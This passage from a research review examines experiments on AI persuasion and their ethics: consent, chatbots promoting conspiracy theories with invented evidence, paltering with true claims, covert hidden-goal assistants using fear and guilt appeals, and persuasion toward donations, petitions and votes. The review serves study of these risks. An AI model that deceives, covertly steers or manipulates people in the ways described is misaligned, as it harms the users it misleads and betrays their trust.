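Researchers who want consent without spoiling the test mostly use one of two compromises. The milder one is to describe the study in general terms. Participants learn that some information may be inaccurate or that they may encounter persuasion, but not what the claims are, which side the model will take or what instructions it has. The conversation can then work more or less normally, but participants know that something might be wrong, which an ordinary user of the same chatbot would have no reason to suspect.

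How easily participants can guess a study's purpose after reading a general consent form depends on what else they see. Someone who has just described a conspiracy theory can guess the purpose when a chatbot then argues strongly about that theory. Guessing was harder in the eight-week study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla because the assistant also helped with other tasks. Other researchers reveal the purpose only at the end. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, fully debriefing participants after they had received advice from chatbots with hidden incentives.

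Authorised deception, in which participants agree in advance to be deceived, lets researchers hide more. Ballot and colleagues used the recruitment platform Prolific to find people who had agreed to this, so they could present an AI as a human. To make the lie convincing, they invented backstories for the supposed humans, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and opened the study only during office hours. For ethical reasons, they also instructed the model to admit that it was an AI if anyone asked, which a hostile operator would be unlikely to do.

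This method narrows the sample. People who tick a box accepting deception may be more relaxed about it than most, or more alert to it because they have encountered it before. Ballot and colleagues then removed 87 participants who doubted that they were talking to a human. They acknowledge that this may have left the people most open to influence, although those removed resembled the others in age, education and initial belief.

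Removing doubters makes sense for studying how people respond to a speaker they believe is human. It is less suitable for estimating a covert campaign's effect, because some of the campaign's targets would also recognise the deception. If a third of targets recognised the bot and moved by 7 points, while the rest moved by 13, the average would be 11, but removing the doubters would give an estimate of 13. Studies that use authorised deception can therefore overstate covert persuasion, even though the general caution that comes with such deception reduces persuasion.

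### What has been measured and what is assumed

Of the effects of consent, researchers have measured the effect of warning participants most directly, but only by adding warnings for people who had already consented. Even Orchinik and Rand's unwarned participants knew they were in a study. Researchers still have to assume what effect that knowledge has, and what effect a typical consent sentence has. A team could measure the sentence's effect by randomly varying it, if an ethics board accepted that the shorter version told people enough.

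Experiments have also estimated the effect of disclosure, but they disagree on its direction. The effect of selection is mostly assumed, because researchers cannot test people who decline. They can show that their results vary little with age or education, and can adjust for trust in AI. One partial remedy would be to offer randomly chosen people higher pay and see whether those who join because of it respond differently, though ethics rules limit how far researchers may use payment to win over reluctant people.

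All the experiments on warnings and speaker labels described here used either corrections of doubtful beliefs or arguments about matters of opinion. Their results may not apply to a chatbot that invents evidence for a falsehood. A warning about inaccuracy might protect people better when the claims are false, or it might do nothing if people cannot tell which claims to doubt.

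## Testing whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods

Four experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, involving 3,996 American adults, provide the most direct evidence on whether a chatbot can talk people into a false belief. An automated fact-checker judged 91 per cent of the participants' chosen theories to be false and only 2 per cent to be true. So when a chatbot argued for a theory and participants came to believe it more strongly, their beliefs nearly always became less accurate.

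### Four experiments on conspiracy theories

In the first experiment, the version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it debunked one. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. But 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while only 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one moved that far toward it. Participants started at about 55 on the 100-point scale, so the average person who heard the case for a theory ended at about 69, leaning toward belief but well short of certainty.

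In their second experiment, with 814 people, Costello and colleagues used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's usual safeguards, which made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, the same rate as the altered version. Promoting the theory raised belief by 11.9 points, and debunking it lowered belief by 12.9 points.

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points, but promotion raised belief by only 4.55 points.

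The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, each with its developer's default safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. The table shows results from all four experiments when the researchers told a model to argue for the theory. The attempt rate is the share of these conversations in which the model argued for it. The last column gives the share of checkable pro-theory claims that the fact-checker rated false.

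| Model | Attempt rate | Change in belief (points) | False supporting claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85.2% | +4.55 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When debunking, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Three of the four newer models raised belief by more than GPT-4o did, but some of the increase may come from differences in conversation length and participants' ages. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 820 to 1,250 for GPT-4o, and their participants were younger on average than those in the first two experiments. Claude raised belief the most of any model, even though the proportion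 of its claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini.

Participants did not seem to think less of the chatbot for promoting falsehoods. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's. In the first, trust in AI also rose more among people who talked to the promoting chatbot (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than among those who talked to the debunking one (0.37 points). Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked having a half-held suspicion confirmed. This result may not generalize, because the debunking chatbots got the higher ratings when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the model complied.

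### Willingness and skill

A model can score low on a persuasion test because it argues badly or because it declines to argue. Let *a* be the attempt rate. Then:

average effect = *a* × (effect when the model complies) + (1 − *a*) × (effect when it does not)

In the third experiment, GPT-4o argued for the theory in 85.2 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In the other 14.8 per cent, it often presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Across all these conversations, belief rose by an average of 4.55 points. The conversations in which the model didn't comply lowered that average by about 2.1 points (0.148 × 14.4), so the others must have contributed about 6.7 points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.852 gives an increase of about 7.8 points when the model complied.

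Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker persuasion in this experiment largely to non-compliance, but non-compliance appears to explain a little under half of the drop. The average effect fell by about 7.4 points between the second experiment and the third, from 11.9 to 4.55. If the model had complied every time and the average effect had been 7.8 points, it would still have fallen by about 4.1 points. The instruction to be accurate made the model less likely to promote conspiracies, and it also weakened the model's case when it did promote them.

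The figure of 7.8 does not measure skill alone, because the model did not always comply with instructions to promote a theory. It may have complied for the theories with the most true evidence in their favour, and might have been less persuasive on the rest. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing promotion with debunking only in conversations where the model would have complied with either instruction. Promotion was still weaker by 3.1 points, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

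GPT-5.2 is a more extreme case. It argued for the theory in 21.4 per cent of the relevant conversations, argued against it in 62.5 per cent and refused in 15.6 per cent, and belief fell by 14 points on average. If it raised belief by 20 points when it complied, about as much as Grok did, the other conversations must have lowered belief by about 23 points on average. If arguing for the theory had no effect, the others must have lowered it by about 18. Both figures are within the range that the other three models achieved when debunking. The average of −14 is therefore equally consistent with a very persuasive model that usually does not comply and with an unpersuasive one.

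Smaller differences in compliance can also distort comparisons between models. Claude appears to be 7.1 points more persuasive than Gemini, but Gemini complied less often. If non-compliance reduced each model's effect by 14.4 points, as it did for GPT-4o in the third experiment, Claude's effect when it complied would be about 24 points and Gemini's about 20, which would shrink the gap to about 4.

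The average effect, counting refusals, is the right figure for people who ask an ordinary assistant about a conspiracy theory, because the effect on them depends on both how often the model complies and how persuasive it is when it does. The effect when the model complies is more informative about disinformation campaigns, because someone planning one can switch to a more compliant model or use one without safeguards. A low average from a model that mostly refuses therefore offers little reassurance about such campaigns.

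### Misleading people with true claims

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to be accurate, although the share of its supporting claims that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Under this instruction, it misled people mostly by choosing true statements that created a false impression, which is often called paltering.

A chatbot could argue that the moon landings were staged without saying anything a fact-checker would correct. It could say that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, that the flag appears to ripple in the footage, and that NASA lost the original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, while leaving out that other countries tracked the spacecraft and that observatories still use reflectors the astronauts left on the moon.

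Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy in each of the first three experiments. In these conversations, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. These increases are close to the overall effects, which suggests that the persuasion did not depend on frequent, obvious lies. But accuracy was not randomly assigned, and the most accurate conversations may have concerned theories with more real evidence behind them, which would be easier to argue for honestly.

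Models that are free to lie seldom rely on paltering (misleading people with true statements) alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) classified the tactics in 3,563 conversations in which a language model or a person argued for an assigned answer to a reasoning question. Only 1.4 per cent contained misleading statements but no false ones. The two human coders agreed less about what counted as misleading than about any other tactic, so researchers may struggle to measure paltering even with the whole transcript.

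A model may slant true information without being told to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 imaginary decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. For each decision, the models wrote a neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to invest. When given a goal, they rarely left facts out, but they tended to put the favourable ones earlier and describe them more warmly, or to soften the unfavourable ones. Calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900", for example, makes it sound smaller without changing the figure.

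Giannouris and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so the effect of such summaries on readers' beliefs remains unknown. A study of that effect should be one of the easier ones in this area to get approved by a review board, because participants would read only true statements about invented products. A corrective debriefing would be harder, because the researchers would have no false claim to rebut and would have to explain how the emphasis had misled people.

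### Quiz answers, puzzles and headlines

Researchers can avoid many ethical difficulties by choosing falsehoods that matter little to anyone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers. For each question, they randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

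Quiz takers working alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by 15.1 points to 55.1 per cent, while human persuaders lowered it by 7.8 points. People chose Claude's wrong answer 45.7 per cent of the time, but that figure overstates its influence, because they would have got about 30 per cent wrong on their own. In a second experiment, with questions that included finance and conspiracy theories, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

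These results address a common doubt about surveys, that people may report a changed belief without holding it. Liu and colleagues' participants lost money when they gave in to a bad argument, and many gave in anyway. But the loss was small, and few people have strong feelings about a trivia question.

Jones and colleagues made the task harder for the persuader. Participants first answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, GPT-4.5 then argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in. Their confidence in these answers averaged 95 per cent. After a conversation of at most five minutes, 42 per cent switched to the wrong answer. When students saw only a one-line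 hint naming the wrong answer, 17 per cent switched. The researchers estimated that about 3 per cent would have switched by chance.

Arguing for the truth seems to help a persuader more when people are already confident in their answer. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from their experiments in which a model disagreed with the participant. When participants were 50 per cent confident, the model was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When they were 90 per cent confident, arguing for the truth raised the model's success rate by about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to persuade.

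The models' willingness to argue for falsehoods affected these experiments too, even though the questions were harmless. Jones and colleagues' models gave up their assigned position in 8 per cent of the conversations in which it was false, and in one of the 1,467 in which it was true. Nearly half of these concessions involved one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size each day. The wrong answer was apparently too hard to defend coherently, so a model can concede because it is unable to argue a position as well as because it refuses to. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, conceded in none of 702 conversations, but the researchers had by then dropped the puzzles that caused the most trouble.

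GPT-5's perfect record contrasts with GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracies, but the models, falsehoods and instructions all differed. Jones and colleagues told the model that participants had consented to temporary deception and would be fully debriefed. A test with harmless questions can therefore give a reasonable idea of how well a model argues for something false, but little indication of whether it would agree to argue for something dangerous.

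The third set of evidence concerns news. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 Americans rate the truth of statements from 1 to 5 before and after an AI system labeled them true or false. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Labeling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. Deceptive explanations had less effect when their logic was faulty.

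Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. This may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. Danry and colleagues also selected the most relevant explanations from several that GPT-3 wrote for each headline. A propagandist would probably do the same, but the result doesn't show how persuasive GPT-3's first attempts would be.

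### What the ethical limits leave untested

Costello and colleagues admitted only people between 25 and 75 on the scale, so no chatbot tried to persuade a firm disbeliever or strengthen a committed believer's view. They name both as important next steps. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of participants matters a great deal. If truth helps a persuader mainly against people who are confident and correct, then experiments on undecided people will show little difference between promoting and debunking, and may exaggerate how easily a chatbot could persuade someone who thinks a theory is nonsense. But a confident answer to a physics puzzle is a poor proxy for a confident view of vaccines, so the size of the error is uncertain.

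A study that warns participants that information might be inaccurate does not test how people respond without a warning. Such warnings vary more between studies than the rules might suggest. Jones and colleagues told participants that the study required some deception. The consent text that Danry and colleagues published mentions questions about information and AI systems but not false feedback. The MIT committee that exempted Costello and colleagues' experiments also exempted Danry and colleagues' study, as a benign behavioural intervention. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes a chatbot study whose review board let the researchers conceal the possibility of misinformation until the debriefing, because real chatbot errors come without warning. These studies differ too much in topic and scale for a comparison to show how the wording affects the results.

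People may also forget what they read. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, but about a fifth of the participants who saw the disclosure did not recall it correctly afterwards. A sentence in a consent form is probably even easier to forget.

Costello and colleagues' conversations were short, averaging four or five messages from the participant, so they don't show what a chatbot could achieve over weeks. Experiments with several rounds have had mixed results. When Claude argued for wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' quiz, its success rate fell by about 1.6 points with each question, apparently because people sometimes knew the answer and began to distrust Claude. Jones and colleagues found that students who learned the right answer after each round also became warier. After four false answers in a row, GPT-4.5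 talked 21 per cent of them out of the correct answer they were surest of, compared with 48 per cent of students who never learned the right answers.

A conspiracy theory resembles the second situation, because people rarely get a definite answer about a secret plot. A chatbot could also earn trust by being right about other things first. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent of people after four correct answers, compared with 55 per cent after two correct and two wrong ones. The chatbots that promoted conspiracies had no such history with the people they were persuading.

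The mock social media posts did not test real posting, but they produced the most encouraging result of the four experiments. Across all models, debunking reduced the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory had much less effect. The proportion rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and did not change detectably with Gemini. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

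In the full sample, which includes GPT-5.2's refusals, debunking shifted people's posts 28 times as much as promotion did. Among conversations in which the models complied, it shifted them about three times as much. It is unclear whether this ratio would hold for real posts. Earlier research has found that stated intentions to share predict real sharing fairly well, but participants who only imagine a post aren't trying to impress friends or writing for a group that already accepts the theory.

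Finally, the researchers corrected everyone in the promotion groups before they left, so the increases in belief describe only the minutes after a conversation.

### Falsehoods nobody has tested

The falsehoods in these experiments either matter little, like the quiz answers, or come from the participants themselves, like the conspiracy theories. Letting people choose a theory they already half believe makes a study easier to defend, because the researchers are strengthening a suspicion rather than creating one. With only these kinds of falsehood, the experiments provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could convince someone of a serious falsehood they had never considered.

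The health falsehoods that researchers have tested are mild. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), 99 Polish students each read a dialogue in which an AI assistant gave advice of varying accuracy about exercise and mental health. They read someone else's conversation and were not seeking treatment for an illness. No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot try to convince patients that a medicine they need is harmful, or parents that a sick child does not need a doctor.

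No published experiment seems to have had a chatbot give people a false date or place for voting in a real election, accuse someone they know of an invented crime, or tell them during a flood that a dangerous road is safe. Researchers also don't seem to have assigned people to hear about invented atrocities by an ethnic group, although some of Costello and colleagues' participants may have chosen theories that blamed one. These gaps are also easy to explain, because in each case a participant who left before the correction, or did not believe it, could come to harm or harm someone else.

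It is hard to say whether chatbots would be more or less persuasive with falsehoods like these. People might check a claim about their own medicine more carefully than one about the moon landings. But they could also be easier to persuade if they are frightened, short of time and unable to check, or if they have no earlier opinion, as with the location of a polling station. The effect varied widely even among conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues compared promotion with debunking, the gap in belief change was 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and 18.3 for theories of a cover-up at Area 51. The average across conspiracy theories is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a chatbot could be with a false diagnosis.

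## Testing persuasion toward harmful or costly actions

If a chatbot talks someone into a false belief during an experiment, the researchers can explain afterwards that it was false. But an explanation doesn't reverse a purchase or a vote already cast, or reach everyone who read a post before its author deleted it. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for harmful or costly actions when they test whether AI can persuade people to take them.

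Researchers can test persuasion toward harmful actions with substitutes in which either the action isn't real or the harm isn't serious. The cheapest is a hypothetical choice, which can include options that would do serious damage in real life, but people may choose more carelessly when they have nothing to lose. Researchers can also ask for a real sacrifice toward something that doesn't exist, such as a donation from a participant's bonus to an invented charity. This shows whether people will act, provided they believe the story, and the researchers can return the money. Another option is to measure real but benign actions, such as giving to a well-known charity. Researchers can also ask what people intend to do, as in the conspiracy experiments with mock social media posts, though people do not always do what they say.

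### Petitions, bonuses and invented supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind researchers ran on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. There were 10,101 participants, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

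Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The second talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third read a set of cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved. Everyone then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it.

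The actions depended on the topic:

- **Public policy.** Participants considered a national issue, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. They could sign a petition and give up some of their bonus (£3 in the United Kingdom) to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** Participants believed they were testing an investment platform, and divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could ask to see a financial adviser about using the same strategy with their own savings. They could also stake an extra £1 or $1 on the strategy, with a chance of doubling it, keeping it or losing half.
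- **Health.** Participants compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus for a trial lasting a few days.

The table gives the percentage of each group that took each action, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts for the three countries combined.

| Action | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot with a hidden goal only | Cards |
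|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a petition | 40.3% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Asked for a financial adviser | 19.7% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Staked the extra bonus | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Asked for a health adviser | 21.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| Gave up bonus for a supplement | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

Only two of the six actions, signing the petition and staking the bonus, were reliably more common after a conversation with a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make the differences look larger than they are. The odds of an action are the share of people who take it divided by the share who don't. For staking the bonus, the odds were 1.52 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards, but only about a fifth more people staked it.

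The chatbots changed opinions more than behaviour. Among people who initially preferred the fund that the chatbot argued against, 65 per cent switched after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 35 per cent after reading the cards. This 30-point gap is about three times the gap in staking the bonus.

In the health experiments, the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and less knowledgeable than those on other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it less engaging, and that the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users. A less cautious model might therefore be more persuasive about health than Gemini was in these experiments.

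In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic when researchers told it to manipulate people, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. But the instruction to manipulate made no reliable difference to any of the six actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, although the researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics, and the chatbot may have used these appeals on people who were already resisting.

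These figures probably understate the total effect of persuasion, because the cards were one-sided too and the figures measure only what the chatbot added to them. The petition results are also harder to interpret, because the researchers always offered a petition that matched the participant's final view. Some of the extra signatures on the chatbot's side may have come from people whose minds it had changed, and others from people who already agreed with it and became more willing to sign.

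It is also doubtful that any of the actions was harmful. If doubling, keeping and halving the £1 were equally likely, people who staked it would end up with £1.17 on average, so a chatbot that encouraged them might have been giving good advice. Signing a petition for a policy one supports is an ordinary part of politics. Akbulut and colleagues accept that their study involved no real-world harm, and say that inducing it in an experiment would be indefensible. The study therefore tests whether a model will use manipulative methods and whether people then make small commitments, but not whether it could get them to do something they would seriously regret.

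Results in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate and pay for supplements, although fewer of them strengthened their views on those topics. These comparisons combine people who talked to chatbots with people who read cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to do these things in general, rather than more influenced by AI.

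### How the researchers protected participants

An internal ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the experiments. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional, and nobody's bonus went into a real investment. Participants could not leave the browser window, which stopped them from looking up the campaign groups and finding that none existed. At the end, they watched a video and read a text explaining the study, then took a compulsory quiz on the explanation.

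The researchers also limited the chatbot, noting that they could make it behave more adversarially with simulated participants than was acceptable with real ones.

The paper does not state whether participants got back the bonus money they gave up. If the researchers returned it, the choice still felt costly when participants made it, but they lost no money in the end. This is the main advantage of using invented products and small sums. But researchers can use this method only for losses they can reverse, which excludes most of the actions that make manipulation worrying, such as stopping a medicine or cutting off a relative.

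### Imaginary choices and the people left out

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) could include worse options because none of the choices was real. Some of the 233 participants considered purchases of a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, and clothes from an online shop. The others considered how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that resembled an online scam, and the harmful responses included blaming oneself.

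Participants rated the options, discussed them for at least ten turns with one of three assistants based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. The first assistant was neutral and tried to help them. The second secretly steered them toward a particular harmful option, and the third did the same but also had a list of established psychological tactics. All three had the participant's results from a short personality test.

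In the emotional situations, people moved to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. In the purchasing situations, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative assistants. For the neutral assistant, the paper gives 35.8 per cent in the abstract and 28.3 per cent in the results section, but both are well below 60 per cent. As in the Google DeepMind experiments, giving the assistant explicit tactics as well as a hidden goal made little difference.

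Few people seemed to notice that the assistant might have an ulterior motive. In the purchasing situations, 13 per cent of those who used the plain manipulative assistant mentioned this in their comments, as did 29 per cent of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about it directly, so others may have suspected it without saying so.

Real decisions would probably change less often, for several reasons. The participants were choosing for an imaginary user with a set budget and requirements, so they could easily give up preferences that weren't their own. The products had no brand names, and participants couldn't look for reviews elsewhere. The measure of harm was also broad, because it counted both people who abandoned the good option and people who moved from one harmful option to another.

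For safety, Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness. Even when a purchase is imaginary, a conversation that encourages self-blame could distress someone with depression, and a chatbot that promotes the wrong weight-loss medication could put someone with an eating disorder at risk. The university's ethics committee approved the study with these exclusions, but would have had good reason to hesitate if it had recruited such people.

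The exclusion matters because the study offers some evidence that vulnerability increases the effect. Even among the healthy participants, those with lower self-esteem were more likely to move toward harmful purchases. The relationship was weak, and the researchers tested many traits, so it could be a chance finding. If it is real, it probably also holds for the people excluded for very low self-esteem or poor health.

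Excluding vulnerable people might hardly change a study's average. Suppose that 10 per cent of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and follow its harmful advice 80 per cent of the time, while everyone else follows it 40 per cent of the time. A study without vulnerable people would report 40 per cent, when the true average is 44. The study would be off by only four percentage points, but it would miss a group that is twice as likely to follow the advice and may suffer far more from doing so. A company deciding whether a chatbot is safe needs to know about that group more than it needs an accurate average.

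Researchers could learn something by having a chatbot recommend the good option to vulnerable people and measuring how closely they follow it. This would be easier to justify than recommending a bad one, but someone who readily takes good advice will not necessarily take bad advice.

### Real donations and signatures

Researchers face fewer obstacles when the action is real but harmless. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign real petitions from organisations such as the Woodland Trust, Refugee Action and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Across two experiments, 14,779 people talked either to a model that tried, without saying so, to persuade them to sign, or to one that discussed an unrelated subject.

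The researchers counted participants as having signed the petition only if they entered their name and email address on a separate site, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it and submitted the form. Persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also raised the share of their bonus that people donated to the organisation by 4.9 percentage points.

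These effects are larger than those on the invented petitions in the Google DeepMind study, but the comparison groups differed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with a conversation about something else, while Akbulut and colleagues compared it with one-sided cards.

The researchers debriefed everyone, but only after the signatures had gone to the petition sites. To protect privacy, they did not store names and email addresses, so they presumably could not have withdrawn a signature for someone who regretted it. The two experiments probably produced about 2,400 signatures that the organisations would not otherwise have received. Some of the causes were contested, such as letting asylum seekers work, and the models argued only in favour of signing, so an opponent of one of these petitions might not consider the experiment harmless.

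The results also suggest that changes in belief may not predict changes in action. Across models and persuasion strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no relationship between how much each one changed attitudes and how much it increased signing. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. One experiment had 15 combinations and the other had eight, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer from a 13-point rise in conspiracy belief how many people would act on the conspiracy.

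Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but most of the increase in signing came from people who did. If the same is true of harmful actions, a chatbot may be more dangerous to people who are already tempted than to those who would need convincing. Testing this would require recruiting people who were already considering a reckless investment or an act of violence, and an ethics board would be especially reluctant to let a chatbot encourage them.

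Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested charitable giving in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part to Save the Children. Before deciding how much to give, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with a model that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

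About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude's conversations nor the fundraisers' had any detectable effect on this second donation. The persuasion had worn off, but the charity still had the first donation. That is a good outcome when the cause is good, but someone persuaded to send their savings to a fraudster loses them permanently, even if the persuasion soon wears off.

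Giving up part of £1 received minutes earlier is very different from losing one's savings. The researchers describe the donation as low-stakes and caution that AI may be more or less persuasive when the stakes are higher. People would probably resist harder if they had more to lose. As with the harmless quiz questions, the results give little indication of whether the model would comply if asked to solicit donations for an obvious scam.

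### Elections and people outside the study

Experiments on voters can also harm people outside the study, because an election result affects everyone. The professional rules on political research recognise this risk.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied voters in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. In the three national elections, they randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day, and how likely they were to vote. The researchers did not observe actual turnout or donations, as a referee pointed out in the paper's peer review file. But the American conversations took place before the election,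 as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* notes, so participants could still act on them.

Randomly assigning participants to conversations supporting either candidate limits the effect on the election, because votes gained on one side offset votes gained on the other. In the United States, the conversations raised the share of people intending to vote for Kamala Harris by 2.13 percentage points in the pro-Harris group, and for Donald Trump by 1.41 points in the pro-Trump group. With 1,000 people in each group, close to the actual number, that would mean about 21 extra votes for Harris and 14 for Trump. The net gain of seven votes would be trivial in a national election and could easily be due to chance.

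The two sides will not always balance so closely. In Canada, conversations in favour of Mark Carney raised his intended vote by 5.0 points. Those in favour of Pierre Poilievre raised his by 7.2 points when the AI used its standard approach, but by only 2.5 when researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. The net effect on an election can therefore depend on how researchers instruct the model. It can also depend on where participants live, because an experiment balanced nationally may still favour one candidate in a close district. Keeping the sample small relative to the likely margin of victory is a more dependable safeguard than balance alone.

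Even a perfect balance between candidates protects only the election result, not the individual voters. Suppose a chatbot uses false claims to win 50 voters for each candidate. The totals do not change, but 100 people have voted differently because they were misled, and none of them benefits from someone else being misled in the opposite direction. In the American experiment, the two sides may not even have been misled equally, since the pro-Trump AI made more inaccurate statements than the pro-Harris one, according to the referee's summary.

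The objection is weaker when people know what they are agreeing to. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. They could treat its arguments like a campaign leaflet, and an adult who changes their mind after hearing an openly partisan case has not obviously been harmed. Consent therefore protects the participants, provided that the claims they hear are reasonably accurate, while balance protects other voters.

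Neither would justify an experiment on voter suppression. If researchers had a chatbot give the wrong polling date to 500 supporters of each of two candidates, the lost votes might cancel out exactly, but up to 1,000 people would have lost their chance to vote. They would hardly have consented to that by accepting a general warning that the chatbot might be inaccurate.

Researchers can avoid any risk of changing an election's result by waiting until the polls have closed, inventing the candidates, or asking people about an election in another country. But participants would then have, respectively, no vote left to change, no history with the candidates, or no stake in who wins.

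## Covert persuasion in everyday settings

The voters in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, but most people who meet a persuasive bot online get no such warning. To study that situation directly, researchers have to try to persuade people without telling them. Two American controversies in 2014, neither involving AI, showed how people react when researchers intervene in their lives without asking.

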